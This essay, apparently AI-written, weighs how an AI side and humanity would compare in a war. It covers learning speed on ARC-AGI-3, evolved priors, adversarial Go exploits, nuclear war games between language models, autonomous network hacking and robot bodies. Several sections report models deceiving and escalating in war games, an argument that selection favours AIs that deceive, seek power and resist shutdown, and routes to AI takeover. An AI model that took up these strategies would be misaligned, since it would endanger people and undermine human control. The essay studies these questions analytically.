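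As with energy, the amount of experience each side needs matters in a conflict only if someone has to build new minds during it. If the AI side had to train a replacement, it could reuse the old data and finish in months, while a human recruit takes about 18 years to raise. AI's need for data would be a bigger disadvantage with skills that nobody has recorded in bulk.

### A test with unfamiliar games

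Adapting to something new is closer to what a war demands, and until recently people had their clearest lead there. Togelius found, for example, that people learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model. The 2026 results overturned that finding for at least one kind of game.

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, launched in March by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. As the foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players have up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a square. They get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

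The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resembling existing games, so that schooling wouldn't help. Players can rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and bump into each other, or that some things on the screen are pursuing a goal. The foundation also limited the role of luck by accepting a level only if random play would beat it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

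The score measures how much experience a player uses up. Every move counts, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan, and for each completed level

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If a person needs 10 moves and an AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)² = 1%. If the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. The 1% case can't occur in official runs, because the foundation stops a model once it uses five times as many moves as the person. A model that finishes just before that limit scores 4%, and one that doesn't finish scores zero.

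Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a player who matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model can earn a little extra by using fewer moves than people do, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%.

To set the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco, without instructions or practice. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

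A score of 100% is a good deal better than a typical person would get. When the foundation says that humans can solve every game, it means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Since human-level AI means AI about as capable as a typical person, 48% is arguably the score to compare it with.

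### Scores in 2026

No frontier model reached 1% in March, but the best had reached 100% by December. The table gives scores on private games, which developers have not seen. The foundation uses the standard setup for every model, while the adapter uses memory features that the model's provider designed.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
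| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder reported the jump to 30.2% in July, which the foundation credited to stronger logical reasoning. The standard-setup scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report of the results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's results table lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but that score presumably comes from an adapter, since it is so far above the standard score.

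The two columns differ because a language model retains nothing between requests. Before every move, the software that runs the model, called a harness, has to send it any information about the game so far that it is meant to use. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, it found that the standard harness kept the model's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model no longer had a record of its early moves.

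OpenAI then turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when space runs out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. The public games are easier than the private ones.

Astra's adapter works the same way, and it both raised the model's score and made it cheaper to run. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 62.7% run without the adapter cost about $26,000, and the 99.9% run with it cost $19,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard setup. Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%,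 as many did at the launch, because the two models ran in different setups.

The title of Constantin's article overstates the case, though. With the same kind of help, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on easier games, so most of the improvement from 38.3% to 99.9% must come from the model. The standard setup also doesn't seem like a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. According to The Decoder, Chollet has accepted general-purpose memory settings as fair, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. And an AI in a conflict would use whichever setup worked best.

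With the adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the ARC Prize Foundation, which had expected people to still need fewer moves even after AI learned to finish the games. It now says that once a frontier model has understood the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

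Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It described each game in its own shorthand, listing where things were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, then added rules for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, or even a notepad, so that test compares unaided people with an AI that can use software.

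People were still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game across 55 of the foundation's private games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Not every model learns like this. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, scores 2.8%, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8%, although a better setup might raise both scores. This matters when estimating how many AIs there could be, because the models that are cheapest to copy may adapt worst.

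A good harness can make up for much of that. The foundation's 2026 competition required entries to run offline on limited hardware, and the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the public leaderboard from an open model compressed to fit on a single graphics card. So an AI doesn't need a data centre to learn unfamiliar games fairly well. But some of the credit belongs to the people who tuned these systems, and such tuning can be narrow. In the foundation's own tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

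Astra may also have practised on similar games. The foundation believes that AI companies had, deliberately or not, trained their models on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence includes a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour code correctly without being told about the code or the benchmark. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, which makes practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. ARC Prize doesn't say in its analysis what Astra trained on. A model that had practised on a million similar games would still have learned something, but its score would overstate how well it copes with unfamiliar situations.

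### From puzzle games to war

The games are much easier to learn than a war would be. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result, and feedback is immediate. The game waits while the player thinks, and the scoring doesn't penalize thinking, so an AI can write thousands of tokens before pressing a key. A player who does badly on a level can restart it. Each game has a definite goal that the player can discover, and people who finished a game typically took about eight minutes.

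In a war, the effect of a decision may take months to appear, and it may never be clear which decision caused it. Losses are also permanent. The most important difference is probably that ARC-AGI-3 has no opponent who studies the player and tries to mislead it. In a war, a pattern that a general notices in the enemy's behavior may be a deliberate deception. ARC Prize says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

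Some parts of a war, such as hacking, do resemble these games, though. Software is mostly predictable and gives quick feedback, and an attacker can often test an intrusion on a private copy of the target's system as many times as it likes. The ARC-AGI-3 results are decent evidence that AI would learn hacking fast, but weak evidence about how fast it would learn to persuade an ally to stay loyal or judge whether a population will put up with an occupation.

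Still, humans can no longer count on grasping unfamiliar rules faster than AI. A year ago, that would have been one of the best arguments for the human side. The remaining argument is that people are better in slow, ambiguous and hostile situations, which may well be true, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it.

### Keeping what was learned

People store what they learn by changing the connections in their brains, and they can keep working while this happens. A language model's weights don't change in ordinary use, so what it learns during a task exists only in its context, the text it can process at one time, and is lost when the task ends unless the system saves it. Researchers working on continual learning are trying to build models that keep what they learn during use.

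The simplest remedy is to take notes. In Frieder's competition entry, each agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of moves. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, which it can still read after its context fills up and restarts. Playing the games doesn't change the model's weights. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's paper prize with a related method, in which the model keeps a complete history of what it saw and did and searches that history with code.

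Unlike human memories, notes don't fade, and another copy of the model can read them within seconds. But the model has to spend tokens rereading them and guess in advance what will be worth writing down. Astra's results suggest that even a very strong model guesses imperfectly. It scored 37 points lower in the standard setup, where it chose what to carry forward in its notes, than when the adapter preserved its reasoning. Notes are also a poor way to teach skills that are hard to put into words, such as riding a bicycle.

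The other remedy is to retrain the model to store the new knowledge in its weights. But the same weights also hold everything the model knew before, so training on new material alone can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers reduce it by mixing old data in with the new, which makes every update bigger and slower, and they then have to test the result.

In practice, companies release new weights in batches. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-6 on 2 September 2026, a GPT-6.1 model on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. These intervals of four and seven weeks roughly show how often a leading company can replace its weights, but not how much each version learned from experience in use. Installing new weights takes far less time than producing them. One version of Frieder's system switched to a different set six hours into a nine-hour run, but Frieder had trained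 that set beforehand.

The length of a conflict therefore matters. Over a few days, an AI could probably manage with notes. Over several years, it could retrain many times if it still had enough chips in one place and enough people or machines to keep them running. It would be worst off in a long war after losing its large data centres, because it would have plenty of new experience and no good way to learn from it. Human guerrillas can keep learning without any equipment, which seems a more durable advantage than being quick at puzzles.

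### Pooling experience

An AI that learns slowly can make up for it in numbers. Suppose that it needs k times as much experience as a person to learn some skill, and that N copies practise at once and combine what they learn. Some of their experience will be wasted, so let e be the fraction that is useful to the group. Then

speed compared with one person = eN / k

and the group learns faster than one person when eN is greater than k. Take k = 1,000, N = 100,000 and e = 0.1. The copies collect the equivalent of 10,000 copies' useful experience, each worth a thousandth of a person's, and learn ten times as fast as one person. A skill that takes a person 1,000 hours would take them 100. With only 5,000 copies, the same sum gives 0.5, and the person is twice as fast.

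Computer games show how well this can work. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2, beat the world champions in 2019 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game in ten months. A professional player has perhaps a year or two of total playing time, so k is in the tens of thousands. This didn't stop OpenAI Five from winning, because OpenAI could run as many games in parallel as it had computers for.

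The weakest part of the formula is e, because nobody can look up its value. If 100,000 identical copies try the same thing in the same situation, they learn only what one copy would have learned, and e is 1/100,000. Keeping e high requires giving the copies different problems and combining their results over networks that an enemy may be trying to cut. Doubling the number of copies will usually lower e, because they run out of different things to try. Records made by one copy can also be a poor substitute for another copy's own attempts, as Genewein and colleagues noted.

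The AI's learning is also limited by how long a single attempt takes, however many copies it runs. To find out whether a bunker will stay dry through the winter, it has to wait until the winter is over. Physical practice is slow for the same reason, and each copy that practises also needs its own machine.

Pooling helps least with rare events that the AI can't repeat. If human forces used a new way of jamming drones in ten attacks a month, and a human analyst needed to see five attacks to work out a defence, that would take the analyst two weeks. An AI with k = 1,000 would need 5,000 attacks, which would take almost 42 years. Even with 100,000 copies studying every attack, it would still have only ten attacks a month to learn from.

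This apparently strong argument for the human side assumes that k is always large, but k varies widely by task. Measured in words, k is about 110,000 for learning language from scratch. For driving, comparing a teenager's 100 hours with Waymo's millions would give a k of at least 10,000, although much of Waymo's driving was ordinary service, not practice. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, k is about 0.5, because Astra used about half as many moves as people. The value of k tends to be large when a system learns by making many small changes to its weights, and it can be small when a trained model reasons about the task it is given.

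An AI analyst would presumably handle the jamming as a human analyst would, by reading the reports and thinking about how radio works. Rare events would then give people an advantage mainly where background knowledge doesn't help, or where the AI can acquire the skill only by training.

The AI could also gain experience of a rare attack by simulating it and letting its copies practise against the simulation. This works if the simulation is accurate, but with a new weapon it often won't be, because the AI would have to know how the weapon works to simulate it. Humans could also save their best surprise for a moment when using it once is enough, though the AI could do the same.

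### Teaching and culture

People pool experience too, and have done so for much longer. Adults teach children not to eat a certain mushroom because it once poisoned someone. Teaching works well for rare events, because one survivor's account can spare everyone else the experience, and people don't need thousands of examples to take the warning seriously.

The weakness of human learning is that each person has to be taught separately. An air force that wants 1,000 more pilots has to train 1,000 people, which takes years, while an AI that has learned to fly needs only more computing power and aircraft.

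The AI side also largely shares the advantage of culture. Language models learn from what people have written, including military manuals and histories, and a model can be trained on far more of this than any officer could read. During a war, the human side could keep new discoveries from the AI by sharing them only on paper or by word of mouth, but this would also slow their spread among people.

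Human variety may help people more than secrecy does. AI copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so a trick that fools one will probably fool them all until they receive a correction, and then it may never work again. People differ in what they fall for, so the same trick would fool only some of them, but some would keep falling for it long after others had published a warning.

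## Evolutionary experience: what humans inherit and what AI borrows

People know some things about danger and about one another without teaching or practice. Newborns turn towards faces within hours of birth, and adults flinch from an object flying at their head before they know what it is. The evolutionary argument for the human side is based on these inherited priors.

The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that every ancestor of everyone alive today survived long enough to reproduce. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that misjudged a leap, overlooked a predator or trusted the wrong ally tended to leave fewer descendants. As a result, humans can see, move, notice threats, deceive, form alliances and recover from injury, mostly without being taught. AI has never had to survive; companies train models to predict text and finish tasks, and when a model makes a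 mistake, its weights are adjusted. Mistakes in war are often fatal, so one would expect humans, who evolved under that penalty, to be better at war.

Moravec's paradox, that checkers is easier for computers than a one-year-old's perception and mobility, seems to support this. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution has refined them for so long, while abstract reasoning is recent and relies on parts of the brain that evolved for other jobs. *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Knight Lee, 2024) gives the example of adding 3,141,593 and 2,718,282. A brain that may do the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second struggles with this sum, because prehistoric people never had to add large numbers.

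If Moravec is right, people should keep their lead longest in the oldest skills, but a skill's age is an imperfect guide. Recognising objects by sight is ancient, yet AI became good at labelling photographs years before it could write a decent essay. The supply of training data probably matters too, since the internet is full of labelled pictures but has very few records of what people's hands feel as they tie a knot.

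### Evolution as a very long training run

Evolution resembles training in that it tries many variants and keeps more of those that do well. Cotra put a number on the comparison in a 2020 report that forecast when AI would transform the economy. One of the report's benchmarks, the evolutionary anchor, assumes that finding a human-level mind takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since neurons first appeared:

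10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The number of seconds is rounded from about 600 million years. The rate comes mostly from tiny worms called nematodes. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and Cotra assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Training the largest Llama 3 model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a few quadrillion times less than the anchor. Cotra gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in the final forecast, and many readers have treated it as an upper limit.

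One objection is that the sum covers brains but leaves out the world they lived in. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board, and a rerun of evolution would need simulated weather, plants and terrain. If those had to be realistic, simulating them might take far more computation than simulating the neurons.

A rough budget suggests that they might not. If the simulation spends another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s on the environment, adding 40% to the total, each 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface gets nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, enough for quite detailed physics. But the same budget gives each nematode only 4,000 FLOP/s, which is far too little if every worm needs its own detailed surroundings. Engineers could save a lot of computation by using smaller populations and a clearer test of success than survival, which depends heavily on luck. Nobody knows whether these savings would be larger than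 the extra computation needed for the environment.

In a conflict, what evolution produced matters more than how much computation it would take to repeat the process. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes. That is far too small to specify the strengths of 10^14 or more synapses, so genes mostly set rules for how a brain grows and learns. The weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 800 gigabytes, a thousand times as much. The 10^41 FLOP figure therefore describes the length of evolution's search, while the result is fairly small. That result might still be more useful in a fight than a much larger file of knowledge from books.

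### A good engineer but a poor strategist

Knight Lee uses the history of natural selection to predict that an AI's abilities will be uneven. Developers can train a skill only if they can tell whether the AI did it well. They can test an engine design in an afternoon, but to test long-term strategy they would have to let the AI make a decision, then wait years to see whether it had advanced the AI's goals. Natural selection tested human strategy this way for hundreds of thousands of years. Selection for engineering skill was weak, because once one person had invented the spear, everyone else could copy it. The first general AI might therefore be better than people at engineering and worse at strategy.

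Seth Herd, replying to the post, agrees that an AI which never evolved to avoid getting killed could have "some nasty blind spots". But Herd thinks people learn strategy mostly from stories of other people's successes and failures, rather than by waiting to see how their own decisions turn out, and an AI can read far more of these stories. Herd adds that extra thinking time can also make up for weaker instincts.

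Lee answers that learning from stories already takes some judgement. People pass on surprising events, leave out awkward details and prefer accounts that confirm what they believe. An unwise person who studied such stories for decades might become a little wiser, but Lee doubts they would improve much further.

Both may overstate evolution's contribution. Our ancestors lived in small groups, so selection may well have favoured people who could judge a rival's temper or keep an ally's loyalty. But their survival never depended on supplying an army of a million or deterring a nuclear attack. Human generals have to learn those things from books and experience, and they often get them wrong.

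Lee points out that an AI with no more strategic sense than a chatbot could still take over if it were able to engineer self-replicating machines, and that it might also build a successor with better judgement. But Lee thinks humans would have a better chance of keeping such an AI under control if it were poor at strategy.

### What human records pass on

Even if an AI inherits nothing directly from evolution, it borrows a great deal from the writing of people who did. For example, a model can learn from text that people bluff when they are weak, without having been in that position.

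Panda and Reddie (2026) explain in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that this borrowing is uneven in nuclear strategy. The classic authors wrote mainly about threats, commitment and resolve. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threat. Officials often discuss the limits of those threats in private, but few of these conversations become public. Panda and Reddie also find little writing about how to de-escalate an intense war, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear exchange. They call this a plausible explanation for how AI models behave, since nobody can trace a model's decision back to the books it learned from.

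Leaders rarely leave a full record of their deliberations, but John F. Kennedy recorded 43 hours of meetings with advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis, about 260,000 words. The recordings are now public, and a model can learn from them how frightened people talked themselves out of a war. Even this record, though, lacks whatever the people in the room learned from each other's faces.

Records also leave out most physical skill, which is hard to put into words. Science is probably the easiest thing to borrow, because scientists write so that strangers can repeat their work.

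### Human exploits against Go programs

The best-known case of a person outwitting a superhuman machine is in the board game Go. Researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. As *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, the attacker builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's stones. KataGo has many chances to escape but fails to detect the danger, and its estimated chance of winning stays high long after its position is lost. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), one of the researchers then learned the strategy and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

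Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was to include examples of the attack in KataGo's training. The resulting versions never lost to the original attacker, but training the attacker further brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. The second was to train a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat the final defender in 81% of games. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with another, and the same kind of attack still worked.

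The new attacks were mostly variations on the old one. The differences are slight to a person, and the defence is no harder. So programs that on average play far better than any human lacked an idea that amateurs pick up easily. This supports the suspicion that an AI could be brilliant overall and still have a blind spot that people don't share.

A computer, not evolved human cunning, found that blind spot by playing a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo. Human forces could do the same in a war if they had a copy of the enemy AI, or of a closely related one, and enough chips to practise on. The AI side would find this harder, because it cannot make a frozen copy of a human general and try a million tricks on it. The same weakness might be easier to fix in a general AI, because a language model can read a warning and a narrow program like KataGo cannot.

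### War games between language models

War games test skills closer to those in the evolutionary claim, because the players can lie. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and announced an intention. Both sides then secretly chose their actions at the same time, and these didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen.

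The table shows wins and losses in the 18 games between different models.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The models easily deceived each other. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which built trust. At moderate levels of violence, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and its opponents never adapted.

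They were worse at noticing when an opponent had changed. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them, despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. But when it faced certain defeat at a deadline, it suddenly escalated. On the final turn of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 kept failing to carry out its threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead launched a nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. People make this kind of mistake too, as the history of surprise attacks shows.

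Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that humans may be less restrained than they seem, because 80 years without nuclear war is a short record.

Panda and Reddie object that games like these show how language models behave, not how humans would act in a crisis. That is a good reason not to use them to predict a war between human governments, but here we want to know how AI behaves. A bigger problem for this question is that no humans played. Claude outplayed two other models, with an 8–4 record, but that doesn't show how it would do against an experienced diplomat. The sample is also small, each scenario was run either with a deadline or without one but not both, and all three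 models now have much stronger successors.

Payne summarises two other studies that offer a little more evidence. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and human national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their choices varied a lot with the wording, and they couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this ruined them, and Anthropic's were more flexible.

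So the models of 2025 could bluff and hold a grudge without any evolutionary past. They were weak at knowing when to stop, which fits the idea that written strategy leaves out restraint. It is less clear that this weakness would help humans. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who clearly will not swerve beats a sensible one. An AI that never concedes might win a confrontation in the same way, or it might start a nuclear war that destroys the power stations it depends on.

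### Computer networks

Evolution did not prepare humans for some parts of a modern conflict, such as attacks on computer networks. People have no innate fear of unpatched software or weak passwords. In this area, humans and AI both depend on what they can learn, and the written record is unusually complete because the systems consist of text and code.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test of hacking ability on its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. It reports that both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network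 on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A defended network would be harder to break into, but the test strongly suggests that an attacker doesn't need evolved instincts.

People are naturally suspicious of a stranger who seems nervous or evasive. This instinct may help slightly on defence, because many intrusions begin by fooling an employee. But an email has no face or tone of voice, and an AI can fake both in a video call.

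### Chimpanzees, dodos and emus

Arguments about AI and humanity often appeal to other species, usually chimpanzees, which are stronger than people but whose survival depends largely on human decisions. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that this is a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards still kill them. Nor do we see the cleverest animal in each place dominating the rest, as we would expect if intelligence reliably won.

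Several replies to the post say that people pulled ahead more by accumulating knowledge over generations than by individual brainpower. One cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes European explorers dying in places where local hunter-gatherers lived well. This seems a better analogy for a conflict between equals than any involving animals, because the explorers had the same kind of brain and evolutionary past as the locals but lacked their local knowledge. An AI starts with much of humanity's written knowledge, but the explorers' deaths also show how much useful knowledge people never write down.

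The dodo analogy was used earlier to warn against assuming that every strong opponent has a matching weakness. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that underdogs win much less often in life than in stories, because people enjoy retelling the exceptions. Neither point helps identify the underdog when both sides are about equally able. But dodos do illustrate a problem with inherited priors. They had evolved on an island without large predators, so they reportedly had little fear of sailors, and they were extinct within about a century of the Dutch landing in 1598. Their long evolutionary experience had not prepared them for humans. Human instincts about threats evolved in response to snakes, heights and other people, and may be similarly useless against an opponent with no body or face.

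The Emu War is the usual counterexample. In 1932, the Australian army sent a major and two soldiers with two machine guns to shoot some 20,000 emus that were damaging wheat farms. The birds scattered and were hard to hit. The major claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, and the army withdrew. A bounty worked much better, and hunters claimed it on more than 57,000 birds in six months of 1934.

The emus survived because they were fast and spread out, and because Australia sent only three men against them. They could never have threatened Australia, so they didn't win in any useful sense. Scattered human survivors might last a long time for the same reasons if an AI had better uses for its machines. Their survival would make the AI's victory incomplete, but it would not mean that humans had won.

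### Selection among AIs

Humans will not evolve noticeably during any conflict, but AIs might. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and armies will select among AIs as nature selects among animals, because AIs vary, successful designs get copied, and some spread better than others. AIs with weaker scruples have more options, since an agent that obeys "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. Hendrycks therefore expects the most influential AIs to deceive, seek power and protect themselves from shutdown.

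Hendrycks thinks this could happen quickly because the number of generations matters more than the number of years. A human generation takes decades, but software can copy and modify itself in seconds, so millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

That number is misleading if most of those generations are never tested. Copying a model a billion times does not improve it if nobody checks which copies do better. If it takes a year to find out whether a strategy worked, ten years allow only ten rounds of selection, however fast the model can be copied. Selection could run much faster for hacking, where an attempt succeeds or fails within hours.

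Training new versions also takes time. Leading companies have recently released new weights every four to seven weeks, which would give roughly 200 to 300 releases in a 25-year human generation. That is far fewer than Hendrycks's billions, but still much faster than human evolution. Engineers also choose what to change, whereas genetic mutations are random.

Another objection is that people do much of the selecting. Dog breeders can make a breed gentler by not breeding from dogs that bite, and AI companies can drop models that deceive their users. Hendrycks answers that a scrupulous company may lose business to a less scrupulous one. This is plausible where cheating is profitable and hard to detect, but customers also avoid products that mislead them.

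Even if Hendrycks is right, selection would not necessarily prepare AIs for a war against humanity. An AI that spreads by winning customers has had practice at pleasing people, but may never have had to defend a data centre. Selfish AIs would also have reasons to compete with one another, so humans could look for allies among them. That would be much harder if the AIs were identical copies with a shared goal.

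## Bodies: movement, physical work and the supply of robots

To kill, subjugate or contain the other, either side has to do physical work such as seizing buildings, guarding roads, carrying fuel and mending cables. Most adults can do all of these jobs passably. An AI has to build, buy or borrow a body for each one, and today's machines are far better than people at some physical jobs and useless at others.

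### What each kind of body does well

The biggest advantage machines have over people is strength. A fit labourer can sustain about 75 watts of mechanical power through a day, while an ordinary car engine can produce 100,000 watts. But people can drive cars too, so the strength of machines helps an AI only where the AI controls the machines and its enemies don't.

People are more dexterous than robots. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, which let a person find a key in a coat pocket without looking. Most robots rely on cameras, and a robot's hand blocks the camera's view of an object just as it grips it. Much of the work that keeps a power station or data centre running requires touch, for example to feel whether a bolt behind a panel has caught its thread.

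Repair is harder to compare. A broken bone heals within a couple of months, without spare parts. A robot can't heal itself, but a mechanic with the right part can fix it in minutes, and can build one working robot from two broken ones. So people have the advantage when the damage is minor and the nearest workshop is far away, while robots have it when the damage is serious and a workshop is nearby.

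People can reproduce without factories, but a child takes about 18 years to become much use in a war. A production line can finish a robot in hours, as long as hundreds of suppliers keep sending parts. Robots can therefore multiply much faster than people while industry survives, but they can't multiply at all if it collapses.

The same person can climb a ladder, wade a stream and crawl through a damaged building. Four-legged robots manage stairs and rubble fairly well, and drones can fly over obstacles, but neither can do much on arrival without some kind of arm. An AI could use a mixture of specialised machines instead of one general body, but it would then have to get the right machine to the right place.

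### Energy carried on board

A body's range depends largely on how much energy it can carry. Fat holds about 37 megajoules per kilogram, about 40 times as much as the 0.9 or so in a good lithium-ion battery cell.

Muscles waste more of it, however. They turn about 22% of the energy in food into mechanical work, while an electric motor with its gears and electronics manages about 85%. The work available from each kilogram is

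fat: 37 × 0.22 ≈ 8.1 MJ

battery: 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77 MJ

The human lead falls from about 40 times to about 10. These are round textbook values, and small changes to them don't matter much. Living fat tissue contains some water, which lowers its energy density to about 32 MJ/kg. The casing and wiring of a complete battery pack lower its energy density to perhaps 0.65 MJ/kg. With those figures the lead is about 13 times.

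A walking person uses energy at a fairly steady rate, about 230 kilojoules per kilometre for someone who weighs 70 kilograms, so one kilogram of fat tissue is enough for about 140 kilometres. The G1, a small humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree that many laboratories use, weighs about 35 kilograms and runs for about two hours on a battery that holds about 1.5 megajoules. If it walked at one metre per second for the whole two hours, it would cover about 7 kilometres and use about 210 kilojoules per kilometre. Per kilogram of body weight, that is nearly twice as much as the person uses.

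The G1 also has to get back to a charger, so it can't go much more than 3 kilometres from one. Makers of larger humanoids advertise four or five hours of battery life, but a person with a rucksack of rice can stay away from roads for a week or more.

None of this matters much indoors. A factory robot can change its battery in a few minutes and keep working through the night, while a person has to sleep. With enough spare batteries and little downtime, one robot could cover three human shifts.

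Machines don't have to run on batteries either. Diesel holds about 43 MJ/kg, and an engine turns at least 35% of that into work, which gives 15 MJ/kg, nearly twice what muscle gets from fat. The human lead in energy storage therefore applies to battery-powered robots, but not to lorries, tanks or ships. Small walking machines are harder to run this way because engines are hot and noisy. The US Marine Corps tested an engine-driven robot to carry loads and shelved it in 2015, largely because it was too loud.

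### Birds, butterflies and aircraft

Flight offers a more direct comparison of evolved and engineered bodies. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) estimates how far two animals and ten machines fly per unit of energy. It also multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, to account for heavy flyers moving more weight. The table shows central estimates for five of the twelve.

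| Flyer | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered drone) | 1,490 | 111.7 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm (model aeroplane) | 32 | 0.12 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |

The best animal beats the best machine by a factor of about 200 on the first measure, while the best machine leads by a factor of about 50 on the second. A monarch butterfly weighs about half a gram, so it can travel very far on very little energy, but it can't carry anything.

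The Zephyr's score on the second measure looks too high. In level flight, lift equals weight, and the energy an aircraft needs is its drag times the distance. Multiplying the score by gravity (9.8) therefore gives the lift-to-drag ratio times the engine's efficiency. For the 747 this comes to 6, which fits a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17 and engines about 35% efficient. For the Zephyr it comes to about 1,100, but the best gliders in the world have a lift-to-drag ratio of only about 70.

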